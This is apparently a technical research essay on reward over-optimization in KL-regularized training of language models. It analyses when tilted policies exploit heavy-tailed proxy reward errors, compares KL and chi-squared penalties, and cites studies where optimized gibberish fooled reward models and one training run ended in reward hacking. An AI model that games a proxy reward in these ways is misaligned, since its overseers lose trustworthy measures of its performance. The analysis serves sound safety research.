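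The system has a freezing temperature below which a few configurations carry most of the weight. Physicists also call this condensation. If the variance is exactly N, the freezing temperature is 1/√(2 ln 2), or about 0.85. For n outputs with standard Gaussian rewards, the same result puts the critical tilt strength at

λ_c = √(2 ln n)

For a million outputs, λ_c is 5.26 and the critical β is 0.19.

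Tilting a standard Gaussian by λ moves its mean to λ. A pool of n outputs contains roughly n exp(−λ²/2) with rewards near λ, and these share most of the weight. Once λ exceeds √(2 ln n), this number is below one, so the pool generally has no rewards that high, and most of the weight goes to its few highest-scoring outputs. Malatesta (2025), in *The Random Energy Model*, shows the effect on the average energy, which falls as the system cools and then stays at its lowest value throughout the frozen phase. The mean reward of a tilted pool likewise rises with λ and then levels off near the largest reward in the pool.

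### The effective number of outputs

A standard measure of condensation is the sum of squared weights,

Y = Σ w_i²

Y is the probability that two independent draws from the weighted pool pick the same output. It equals 1/n if all weights are equal and 1 if one output has all the weight, so 1/Y is an effective number of outputs. For n standard Gaussian rewards and a weak tilt, 1/Y is about n exp(−λ²). With a million rewards, this gives 370,000 at β = 1 and roughly 20,000 at β = 0.5.

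Below the freezing temperature β_c, Y no longer goes to zero as n grows. Its mean tends to

1 − β/β_c

Malatesta derives this by looking at the lowest energies, which correspond to the highest rewards. Near the largest reward, the tail surprisal h is nearly linear, with slope 1/β_c. Raising the reward by x makes outputs exp(x/β_c) times rarer but multiplies their weight by exp(x/β). The number of outputs with unnormalized weight above z is therefore proportional to z^(−m), where m = β/β_c. If m is below 1, this power law has an infinite mean, and the few largest weights make up most of the sum. After normalization, the density of outputs with weight w is proportional to w^(−1−m)(1 − w)^(m−1), and integrating w² against it gives 1 − m.

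At half the freezing temperature, the mean of Y is ½. Integrating the same density shows that in 64% of large pools, one output has more than half of the weight, and in 21%, one output has more than 90%. The remaining weight is divided among a great many outputs, each with a tiny share.

Y also varies a lot between pools, so the effective number of outputs in one pool is a poor estimate of the number in another. Derrida and Toulouse (1985), in *Sample to sample fluctuations in the random energy model*, calculated the full distribution of Y and found that the variation persists however large the system is. The variance of Y is m(1 − m)/3, so at half the freezing temperature the standard deviation is 0.29.

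*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses a different effective number, n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence of the weights from uniform. For Gaussian rewards above freezing, this number is about n exp(−λ²/2). With a million outputs, that is about 610,000 at β = 1 and 135,000 at β = 0.5. The effective number is never smaller than 1/Y, which is more sensitive to a few large weights. The formula n exp(−λ²/2) falls to 1 at λ_c, where the KL divergence of the ideal tilt equals ln n.

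### Thresholds for other tails

For a general reward, the pool contains about n exp(−h(t)) outputs with rewards near t. Their combined weight, before normalization, is about

n exp(λt − h(t))

Few outputs in the pool have rewards above t_n, the typical largest reward, which satisfies h(t_n) = ln n. Whether tilting puts most of the pool's probability on a few outputs depends on where λt − h(t) is largest between ordinary rewards and t_n.

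If h is convex, as for a Gaussian, the expression rises until the slope of h equals λ and then falls. When that point lies below t_n, many outputs share the weight. When it lies beyond t_n, the top few outputs get most of it. Condensation therefore begins when

λ > h′(t_n)

*On the existence of a glass transition in a Random Energy Model* (Angeletti, Bertin and Abry, 2013) derives this threshold for energies that are sums of many independent parts and shows that the entropy per part reaches zero there. In our terms, the KL divergence of the tilt reaches ln n at that point. For a million Gaussian rewards, the slope at t_n is 4.95, slightly below √(2 ln n) = 5.26, and the ratio of the two tends to 1 as n grows.

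For an exponential reward with mean 1, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the critical β is 1 for any large n, the same as for the full distribution.

The slope rule fails when h is concave. The expression λt − h(t) then has its maximum at one of the two ends, either among ordinary outputs or at the largest reward. Bouchaud and Mézard (1997), in *Universality Classes for Extreme Value Statistics*, work out this case for Weibull-type tails. Ordinary outputs have a combined weight of roughly n, so the largest reward takes over when exp(λt_n) exceeds n, or

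λt_n > ln n

For a million draws from a Weibull distribution with shape ½, t_n is 191 and the critical β is 13.8. The slope rule would give 28, which is too high. At β = 20, an output with a reward of 191 has an unnormalized weight of about 14,000, while the others total more than a million. At β = 10, its weight is 195 million and the ordinary outputs total about 1.3 million.

The change is also more abrupt than with Gaussian rewards, where the mean of Y rises gradually from zero. As β falls past the critical value in a large pool, the mean of Y jumps from near zero to 1 − θ, where θ is the Weibull shape. For θ = ½, it jumps to ½.

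We can make the same comparison for a Pareto reward, although Bouchaud and Mézard's calculation doesn't cover power laws. The table uses the large-n approximations √(2 ln n) for the Gaussian and t_n/ln n for the two heavy tails.

| Reward | Typical largest of a million | Critical β, n = 8,192 | Critical β, n = 1,000,000 | Critical β, n = 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 4.75 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
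| Exponential, mean 1 | 13.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | 191 | 9.0 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 100 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 48 |

The Pareto values are the least certain because the largest reward varies so much between pools. In 80% of pools of a million draws, it lies between 76 and 212, which corresponds to a critical β between 5.5 and 15.

Drawing more outputs thus has opposite effects for rewards with tails lighter and heavier than exponential. With a Gaussian reward, the critical β falls as n grows, so a larger pool can prevent condensation at any fixed β. With a heavy-tailed reward, the critical β rises without limit, so any fixed β leads to condensation once the pool is large enough. No optimal policy exists for the Weibull reward at any β, but this is not apparent in smaller pools. At β = 20, a pool of 8,192 looks well-behaved, with a mean reward of 4 or 5 compared with 2 under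 π0, and so does a pool of a million. In a pool of a billion, one output typically carries about half of the weight.

Ties for the highest reward can prevent condensation. Angeletti and colleagues show that if each part of the energy has a positive probability of taking its lowest value, the freezing transition disappears once the number of configurations grows fast enough. For example, if the reward is pass/fail and π0 passes 1% of the time, a pool of 8,192 outputs contains about 82 that pass, and these have equal weight however small β is.

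### A rigorous check for light tails

Ben Arous, Bogachev and Molchanov (2005), in *Limit theorems for sums of random exponentials*, study Σ exp(λU_i) as λ and n grow together. Their results for unbounded rewards assume that h grows roughly like t^ρ for some ρ above 1. They prove that if n grows fast enough relative to λ, the sum divided by its expected value tends to 1, and that this law of large numbers breaks down at a critical rate of growth. For h(t) = t^ρ/ρ, their critical rate is

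ln n = λ^(ρ/(ρ−1)) / ρ

Setting λ equal to the slope of h at t_n gives the same equation. Their theorems don't apply to the other three rows of the table. When the reward U is exponentially distributed, we can check the threshold directly, because exp(λU) then has a Pareto distribution with index β, whose mean is infinite when β is 1 or less.

Ben Arous and colleagues also find an earlier threshold, at half the critical λ, beyond which the central limit theorem fails. Between the two thresholds, the sum is still close to its expected value, but its fluctuations are no longer Gaussian and the usual error bars are unreliable. For Gaussian rewards, the earlier threshold is where the KL divergence of the tilt reaches a quarter of ln n, which is only 2.25 nats for 8,192 outputs.

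### Tilted pools of language-model responses

Aouad and colleagues used this kind of reweighting to study over-optimization without training a policy. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a language model with 4 billion parameters and scored them with a proxy reward model. At various λ, they computed the weights w_i, the weighted average of the responses' gold scores, and the KL divergence of the weights from uniform. The weights give the exact optimum for each pool, so the results don't depend on how well a reinforcement learning algorithm works.

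The peak gold score grew with the amount of preference data in much the same way under tilting as under best-of-n. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because both methods choose from the same responses, and tilting a pool becomes best-of-8,192 as β goes to zero. Aouad and colleagues don't report an effective number of responses, so we can't tell how close the tilted pools were to condensation when their gold scores peaked.

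The KL divergence of the weights on a pool of 8,192 responses can't exceed ln 8,192, or 9.01 nats, however small β is. For a standard Gaussian reward at β = 0.1, the ideal tilt has a mean of 10 and a KL divergence of 50 nats. The tilted pool's mean can't exceed the largest reward in the pool, which is typically about 3.7. If the proxy reward levels off as λ increases, the pool may contain no better responses.

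The estimates become unreliable well before 9 nats. Importance sampling reweights a sample from one distribution to estimate averages under another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence, where the exponent can vary by a few standard deviations of the log-ratio. For a standard Gaussian reward, the log-ratio under the tilt has mean λ²/2, which is the KL divergence, and standard deviation λ. If we add two standard deviations to the mean, λ = 2 requires exp(6), or about 400 draws, and λ = 3 requires exp(10.5), or about 36,000. A pool of 8,192 draws is adequate up to about 3 nats.

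With too few draws, the estimate can be badly wrong yet vary little between pools. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this for outputs whose log-ratio is below a level somewhat less than the KL divergence. These outputs may have very little probability under the true tilt, but a small pool usually contains only these outputs, so the estimate of their probability is 1.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a more encouraging bound. Soft best-of-n draws a pool of n outputs and picks one with probabilities w_i. Its KL divergence from the ideal tilt shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, but the constant depends on λ. For a standard Gaussian reward, Jensen's inequality bounds the divergence of the tilt from the soft best-of-n policy by [exp(λ²) − 1]/n. With n = 8,192, this bound is 0.007 nats at λ = 2, about 1 nat at λ = 3, and more than 1,000 nats at λ = 4, which is too large to be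 useful.

With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can have a tiny KL divergence from π0 and still depend on outputs that no pool contains. In an earlier example, a policy raised the mean of a Pareto reward by 15 with a divergence of 0.02 nats, by producing an output with reward above 10,000 once in a thousand attempts. The error bound of Chatterjee and Diaconis is proportional to the root-mean-square of the quantity being estimated, which for this policy's reward is about 550, far larger than the rise of 15. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a handful of draws is enough, even though the exponential of 0.02 is about 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate rule for rare events, which depends on the KL divergence of the policy restricted to the event. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the precise version of this rule also depends on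 how much the log-ratio varies. Here, all the extreme outputs have the same log-ratio, and the rule requires about a trillion draws.

If no response in a pool of 8,192 has an extreme error, we can conclude only that such errors are probably rarer than about one in a few thousand for that prompt. Training can reach much rarer errors because it draws new outputs from the updated policy at every step. If π0 sometimes produces a mild form of an error, reinforcing that form can make more extreme forms common enough to sample. Kwa and colleagues' experiment with the word "the" followed this pattern.

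## Do the results apply to language models, whose outputs are finite in number?

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many possible outputs. One of them has the highest reward, so the reward is bounded and its MGF is finite at every λ. An optimal policy therefore exists for every β, however small. Strictly speaking, such a reward can't be heavy-tailed, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

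Kwa and colleagues accept this, but they still call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. The example with capped Pareto errors supports this view, because an optimal policy existed at every β, but at β = 1 it almost always produced errors near the cap.

The reply leaves open how large is large enough. For a finite set of outputs, we can answer that without classifying the tail.

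### Reward per nat of surprisal

Write s(y) for the surprisal of an output y under π0. The formula for the tilt then becomes

π_λ(y) = exp{[U(y) − βs(y) − β ln Z] / β}

A probability can't exceed one, so U(y) − βs(y) is at most β ln Z. An output gets a sizable share of the tilted probability only if its U(y) − βs(y) is within a few multiples of β of that limit.

Usually many outputs share the same flaw, so it is better to apply the formula to a whole class. Call a class of outputs that the reward model badly overrates an exploit. Suppose that each of these outputs has reward u and that the class as a whole has surprisal s. Let m be β ln Z calculated without the exploit, which is the highest value the objective can reach if the policy never uses it. Under the tilt, the odds of the exploit against everything else are

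exp[(u − m − βs) / β]

The exploit therefore has more than half of the probability when (u − m)/s, its extra reward per nat of surprisal, is greater than β.

A string of 133 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000, has a surprisal of 133 × ln 32,000, or about 1,380 nats, under that uniform distribution. No base policy can make such strings less surprising on average, because their average log-probability is highest when all of them are equally likely. At β = 0.1, a string with this surprisal needs a reward about 138 above m before the policy favors it.

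The change is abrupt when the surprisal is large. Suppose an exploit has a surprisal of 100 nats and m is fixed. The odds are about 9,000 to 1 against the exploit when β is 10% above the critical value, and about 67,000 to 1 in favor when β is 10% below it.

The surprisal of a class can be far lower than that of its members. If π0 is uncertain by about one nat per token, a sensible reply of 133 tokens might have a surprisal of 133 nats, but there are so many sensible replies that together they make up most of the probability. Likewise, if 10^100 equally unlikely nonsense strings all trigger the same error, the class has 230 nats less surprisal than any one of them, which reduces the reward needed by 23 at β = 0.1.

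As an example of the test, suppose ordinary outputs have Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, and set β to 0.224σ. Without an exploit, the optimal policy then has a KL divergence of 10 nats, and m is 2.24σ above the average reward. The table gives the score at which an exploit gets half of the optimal policy's probability. It also gives the score that a Gaussian reward would exceed with the same surprisal as the exploit.

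| Surprisal, in nats | Gaussian score, in σ above average | Score an exploit needs, in σ above average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 24.6 |
| 1,380 | 52.4 | 311 |

The scores in the last column rise along a straight line with slope β, whereas the Gaussian scores flatten out below it. With a heavy tail, the scores would eventually rise faster than any straight line, so they would cross this one if the range of rewards were wide enough. The crossing point gives "sufficiently large" a precise meaning.

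### Tests from 2024

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for texts by Llama 7B-chat looked light-tailed. Its scores for random tokens could have been light- or heavy-tailed, and they included an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Pythia model's scores for random strings looked roughly Gaussian. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results for Llama's texts, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

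These tests measure U, while the theorems about true utility concern the error X. If X and V are independent, this makes little difference, because a very large X combined with an ordinary V gives a very large U, so a heavy tail in X would show up in U. If they are not independent, the tests could miss a heavy tail in X if the largest overestimates fell on outputs with equally extreme negative utility. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual.

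Because sampling can't reach far into the tail, Kwa and colleagues also ran a gradient-guided search for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best string had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Its surprisal under Llama was about 1,340 nats, or 10.1 per token, nearly as high as the 10.4 per token for a uniformly random string.

The string gains an extra 1.9 reward for 1,340 nats of KL divergence, or 0.0014 per nat. At β = 0.1, it would need an extra reward of about 134 to offset the KL penalty. Even at β = 0.0014 it would be a poor choice, because keeping only the best thousandth of Llama's texts would take 6.9 nats, for a penalty of just 0.01 reward.

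Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that uses the string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. They calculate that its KL divergence from Llama is 13.35 nats, about the same as for best-of-1.7-million. They report a gain of 0.0257 in expected reward, but 1% of the difference between their two rewards is 0.0190. Either figure is far below what selecting Llama's best texts would achieve with the same divergence, as they conclude.

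The search is weaker evidence than it may seem from these numbers. It covered a tiny fraction of about 10^599 possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a tail heavy enough to matter. It also looked only for high reward. The dangerous strings for a KL-regularized policy are those with high reward *per nat* of surprisal, and a search for them would maximize U(y) − βs(y). A fluent text whose surprisal is 30 nats higher than that of ordinary replies could be a much better exploit than any string of nonsense, even if its reward is lower.

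### Scores of newer reward models

Later work has larger samples and better reward models. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They could compare the scores of correct and incorrect responses because the problems have checkable answers.

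They report summary statistics for three pairings of a dataset and a language model. The variance of the scores ranges from 0.37 to 74, depending on the reward model, the pairing and whether the responses were correct. The effect of a given β depends on this variance. If the scores for a prompt were Gaussian, the optimal policy would reach a KL divergence of 10 nats at β = 0.14 for the smallest variance and at β = 1.9 for the largest.

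The shapes look light-tailed on the whole. In 26 of the 36 sets of scores, the skew is negative, so the longer tail is on the low side. But a good fit to a whole distribution is weak evidence about its far tail. For correct answers scored by one of the reward models, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a Gaussian passed a goodness-of-fit test on 47% of problems and a skewed Gaussian on 74%. A skewed Student t-distribution, which is heavy-tailed, passed most often, on 81%, though it has an extra parameter to adjust.

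*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fits a Gaussian curve to only the top 20% of the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to outputs on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The fit was close in all nine of the paper's additional examples, even though the rest of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks. Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise say that common open reward models are often approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in the models' training data, so the researchers had to create heavy tails artificially for their experiments.

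Optimization can find scores that none of these samples reach. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) found that the same Skywork model gave optimized gibberish an average score of up to 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens. Someone who had scored only random strings would not have expected this, because the best of eight averaged −2.3.

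A rough comparison suggests that a KL penalty of ordinary strength relative to the spread of scores would keep a policy away from text this strange, but that a much weaker one might not. Yano and colleagues found that correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had an average score of 11 from this reward model, with a variance of 22. A score of 43.8 is 7 standard deviations above that average. With the penalty used in the table above, gibberish would take over only if its surprisal as a class were below about 21 nats, meaning that π0 produced it more than once in a billion or two replies. On MATH, a harder set, the average was 18 and the variance 53, and the limit would be only 6 nats. The comparison is rough because the gibberish answered different prompts.

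### Why tail estimates are unreliable

Fitted tails are easy to overinterpret. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated ξ, the shape parameter from extreme value theory, which is positive for power laws. The estimates used toxicity scores for text by four language models, with 30,000 prompts per model.

The estimates of ξ ranged from 0.91 to 1.21 on the original scale, where every score lies between 0 and 1. Taken at face value, they describe power laws with an infinite or barely finite mean, which is impossible for bounded scores. Zhou then converted each score p to its logit, ln[p/(1 − p)], and refitted the top 1%. The estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0.00, which indicates light tails. Zhou attributes the original estimates to scores piling up near 1.

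When a probability p is small, its logit is close to ln p. If ln p has an exponential tail, p has a power-law tail until it approaches 1. The same classifier's scores can therefore look heavy-tailed as probabilities and light-tailed as logits. For KL-regularized training, what matters is the scale on which the optimizer receives the reward. If the reward is a probability between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the base model is at most 1/β nats, but if the reward is the logit, the divergence might be much larger.

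Small samples can also give misleading estimates of ξ. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found that adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise ξ by 0.28, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reveal a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes at least 1,570 observations above the threshold in each group, or about 31,000 prompts per group if the threshold is set at the top 5%. Zhou also notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit this kind of tail model or check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

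### Penalty coefficients in published experiments

The other side of the comparison is β. The table places some published values on the same scale as the random string.

| β | Where it appears | Nats that one unit of reward pays for | Extra reward needed at 1,380 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zhang, Li and colleagues, dialogue | 1 | 1,380 |
| 0.3 | Ackermann and colleagues, summaries | 3.3 | 414 |
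| 0.06 | Ackermann and colleagues, summaries | 17 | 83 |
| 0.001 | *AGPO*, mathematics | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 0 | *AGPO*, mathematics | unlimited | any |

The last two rows come from *AGPO* (2026), which compares β = 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 for training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model solved 77.2% of MATH problems on the first attempt with no penalty and 76.3% with β = 0.001. On AIME 2024 the figures were 30.1% and 28.5%. *AGPO* prefers β = 0 in practice, but reports that performance dropped noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

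With coefficients this small, the tail class of the reward hardly matters. Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to all others. This reward is bounded, so its tail is as light as possible. But at β = 0.001, if π0 can't solve a problem at all, a wrong answer that the checker accepts is worth producing even if its surprisal is close to 1,000 nats. With no penalty, every optimal policy produces only top-scoring outputs, and any surprisal is acceptable. The accuracy of the checker protects the policy in such runs, as does the difficulty of finding an exploit that π0 would almost never sample.

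Learned reward models can be in a similar position. If the best ordinary replies scored like GPT-5's on the Skywork model, gibberish scoring 43.8 would get about 26 more reward. That difference would offset 26 nats of surprisal at β = 1, 263 at β = 0.1, and 26,000 at β = 0.001. The last figure is more than the surprisal of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000.

Training algorithms can also rescale the reward. GRPO in its usual form subtracts the average reward of a group of replies to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation, so its β is measured in standard deviations of reward per nat. As the policy's replies become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks, and the same β becomes a smaller penalty in raw reward. Standardization also limits the influence of a single extreme score. In a group of eight, one reply can be at most 2.65 standard deviations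 above the group's average, however large its reward is. An algorithm that standardizes rewards this way does not exactly maximize E[U] − β KL(π‖π0), so the theorems describe it only loosely.

### What remains of the infinite theorems

For a real model, a tail class describes how reward grows with surprisal over a limited range, and over a short range the classes differ much less than they do in the limit. Suppose the reward can't exceed 44. If it otherwise has an exponential tail with mean 1, the top scores start to dominate the tilt when β falls to about 1. This happens at about 4 for a Pareto tail with index 3 and at about 7 for a Weibull tail with shape ½. Under the theorem for unlimited rewards, no β is safe for the last two, but with this cap a β of 10 would be enough for both. If the cap were a million, the Pareto tail would require a β of about 24,000.

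The relevant range of surprisal extends well past the KL budget, because a policy can use very unlikely outputs occasionally. The two-term formula for KL divergence implies that a policy within k nats of π0 can give an event of surprisal s a probability of at most

(k + ln 2) / s

With a budget of 10 nats, outputs with a total surprisal of 1,340 nats can therefore make up at most 0.8% of what the policy produces. If they score 26 more than ordinary replies, they add at most 0.21 to the expected reward. If they scored a million more, they could add 8,000. So a limited range of scores limits the effect of exploits in the far tail more than their rarity does.

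Direct sampling covers only the beginning of this range. A sample of 10,000 responses shows events with surprisals up to about 9 nats. For a KL budget of 10 nats, the bound on the policy's probability of producing anything rarer is above 100%, so the sample alone doesn't limit that probability. To limit the unseen outputs to 1% of the policy's probability, we would have to know the rewards of all events with surprisals up to about 1,070 nats.

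The statistics from Yano and colleagues show how much the reach of the budget can matter even if every tail is Gaussian. In most of their cases, correct answers have a higher average score but incorrect ones have a larger variance. A weak tilt then favors correct answers, and a strong enough tilt favors incorrect ones. Writing μ_c and σ_c for the mean and standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of incorrect answers, the share of correct answers falls back to its value under π0 when

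β = (σ_w² − σ_c²) / [2(μ_c − μ_w)]

As a rough illustration, suppose the summary statistics described a single problem. For RAMO-Llama3.1-8B on GSM8K, the formula gives β = 0.38, at which the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 2 to 5 nats. For the Skywork model on MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, β is similar, at 0.47, but the KL divergence is about 100 nats. Best-of-n sampling could reach the first reversal with at most a few hundred draws. The second reversal would require the scores to stay Gaussian far beyond the range that 10,000 responses, or even 10 trillion, could confirm.

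Yano and colleagues ran experiments up to best-of-8,192, or about 8 nats, and saw both outcomes. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192. On the subset of problems they class as reward hacking, it fell from 16% to 5%.

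## Would a penalty other than KL divergence do better?

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The policy behind Theorem 1 could therefore produce, once in a thousand outputs, something that π0 would produce once in a trillion. The ratio for such an output is a billion, but its logarithm is only 20.7, and the KL divergence was 0.02 nats. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

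χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) [π(y)/π0(y) − 1]

For the same policy it is about one million.

### The best policy under other divergences

An f-divergence is the average of f(w) under π0, where w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(w) = w ln w gives KL divergence, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives chi-squared divergence.

To maximize E[U] minus β times the divergence, we choose w for each output, with the condition that w averages to one under π0. If ν is the Lagrange multiplier for that condition, an output with reward U contributes

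w(U − ν) − βf(w)

The best w satisfies f′(w) = (U − ν)/β, or is zero if the contribution falls from the start as w rises from zero. For KL divergence, f′(w) = ln w + 1, which gives the exponential tilt again. For chi-squared, f′(w) = 2(w − 1), and the solution is a straight line above a cutoff t:

w = (U − t)/(2β) if U > t, and 0 otherwise

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same general rule but defines the chi-squared divergence as half the one used here.

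Rényi divergences form a family indexed by an order α:

D_α(π‖π0) = ln(E[w^α]) / (α − 1)

with the expectation under π0. As α approaches 1 this becomes KL divergence. At order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio. Zhang and colleagues prove that under a Rényi budget the best w is proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)) above a cutoff, unless the budget is large enough for the policy to produce only top-scoring outputs.

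The exponent goes to zero as α grows, so the reweighting approaches a constant. With a hard cap C on the ratio π/π0, the best policy samples only from the top-scoring 1/C of π0's outputs. Jessica Taylor proposed such policies in 2016 and called them quantilizers.

| Limit on | Best w above the cutoff | What must be finite | Pareto rewards it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | exponential (no cutoff) | MGF at some λ > 0 | none |
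| Rényi divergence, order α | power 1/(α − 1) | moment of order α/(α − 1) | index above α/(α − 1) |
| Chi-squared divergence | linear | second moment | index above 2 |
| Largest ratio | constant | mean | index above 1 |

The third column follows from Hölder's inequality. The expected reward is the average of wU under π0. It is finite for every w with a finite moment of order α exactly when the upper tail of U has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). If that moment is infinite, some policy has infinite expected reward at a finite divergence, and mixing that policy with π0 brings the divergence as close to zero as we like.

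All moments of lognormal and Weibull rewards are finite, so any α above 1 is enough for them. Even α = 1.01 works, because it requires only a finite 101st moment.

Each divergence thus has its own dividing line. Suppose we raise the mean by c by giving outputs above a high threshold t a probability of c/t, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The chi-squared divergence is then about

c² / [t² P(U > t)]

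With a tail of 1/t², this is the same at every threshold, just as the KL divergence is for an exponential tail.

### What a chi-squared limit guarantees

Let the error X have standard deviation σ_X under π0. Since w − 1 averages to zero under π0, the rise in expected error is the average of (w − 1)(X − E[X]). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

σ_X √χ²

A limit on chi-squared divergence bounds the rise in expected error whenever the error has finite variance. For the Pareto error with index 3, a chi-squared divergence of at most 1 keeps the rise to at most 0.87. Every policy within that limit has a KL divergence of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but limiting KL divergence to 0.69 nats would not bound the rise.

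The true gain also has a simple form as long as no output falls below the cutoff. In that case w = 1 + (U − E[U])/(2β), and the change in the expectation of any quantity is its covariance with U, divided by 2β. If V and X are independent, we get

- a rise of σ_V²/(2β) in expected V
- a rise of σ_X²/(2β) in expected X
- a chi-squared divergence of (σ_V² + σ_X²)/(4β²).

Utility and error rise in proportion to their variances, as they do under the exponential tilt when both are Gaussian, but here the result holds for any distributions with finite variance. Eliminating β gives a true gain of ρσ_V√χ², where ρ is again the correlation between V and U under π0. This formula does not require independence.

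Suppose V is a standard Gaussian and the error is an independent Pareto variable with index 3, capped at 10,000. Under a chi-squared limit of 0.25, almost no outputs fall below the cutoff, the true gain is about 0.38, and the error rises by 0.28. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of at most 0.22 nats. If the policy were instead optimized under a KL limit of 0.22 nats, the error would rise by about 90 and the true gain would be 0.0025.

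The earlier example with three outputs shows the difference more clearly. Their base probabilities were 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001, their rewards 0, 1 and 10, and their true utilities 0, 1 and 0. If we raise the chi-squared limit until the cutoff reaches the lowest reward, w is proportional to the reward. The useful output then gets 99% of the probability and the overrated one 1%. The exponential tilt with the same KL divergence, 2.3 nats, gives the useful output 14% and the overrated one 31%.

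The problem returns when the limit is looser. The overrated output gets half the probability at a chi-squared divergence of about 2,500 and all of it at 9,999.

A loose enough chi-squared limit also fails when errors are independent and heavy-tailed. Weighting outputs by (U − t) above a cutoff t is equivalent to mixing the selections that keep all outputs above a threshold, over every threshold higher than t. By Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues, the true gain from such selections can vanish as the threshold rises, and when it does, the true gain from the (U − t) weighting vanishes too as t rises. For the uncapped Pareto error with index 3 and a standard Gaussian V, a cutoff of 100 gives a true gain of about 0.02, at a chi-squared divergence of about 4 million. So although a chi-squared limit bounds the damage from the error, someone still has to choose the limit well.

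The main practical advantage of a chi-squared penalty may be that outputs too rare to sample matter less. A policy within a chi-squared divergence D of π0 can give an event of base probability q a probability of at most about q + √(Dq). With D = 10, an event rarer than one in 100,000 under π0 can make up only about 1% of what the policy produces, and a few hundred thousand samples from π0 would reveal most events more common than that. A chi-squared divergence of 10 also implies a KL divergence of at most 2.4 nats. If we knew only that the KL divergence was below 2.4 nats, we would need to know the rewards of events with surprisals up to about 245 nats to have the same assurance.

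### Proxies that correlate with true utility

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the Cauchy–Schwarz argument into a guarantee about true utility. They assume only that the proxy has a positive correlation ρ with true utility under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 states that for any policy that never produces anything π0 could not,

true gain / σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) × [rise in E[U] / σ_U − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

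To prove it, we scale U and V to have mean zero and variance one under π0. The scaled U minus ρ times the scaled V then has variance 1 − ρ², so its mean under the new policy is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

If the proxy reward rises by more than σ_U√((1 − ρ²)χ²), true utility must have risen too. In the three-output example, ρ is 0.95. When the policy gives the useful output 99% probability, the theorem guarantees that true utility rises by at least 0.68, and it actually rises by 0.89.

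The guarantee is not always available. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases for every ρ between 0 and 1 in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the lower bound positive. The variances and the correlation also have to be estimated from samples, and nobody would see an error of a million that occurs once in a trillion outputs, though it adds 1 to the variance of X. This problem is smaller for a reward model with a limited range, where an error of 44 that occurs once in a million outputs adds only 0.002.

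For language models, they trained a policy based on Pythia 1.4B, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. For each penalty, the table gives the median true reward and standard deviation over five random seeds, at the best coefficient they found.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
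| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |

Either penalty prevents the collapse. The difference of 0.13 between them is half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared gives a better typical result. The evidence that chi-squared is more reliable is a little stronger. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies with the base policy, the chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of the five ended in reward hacking.

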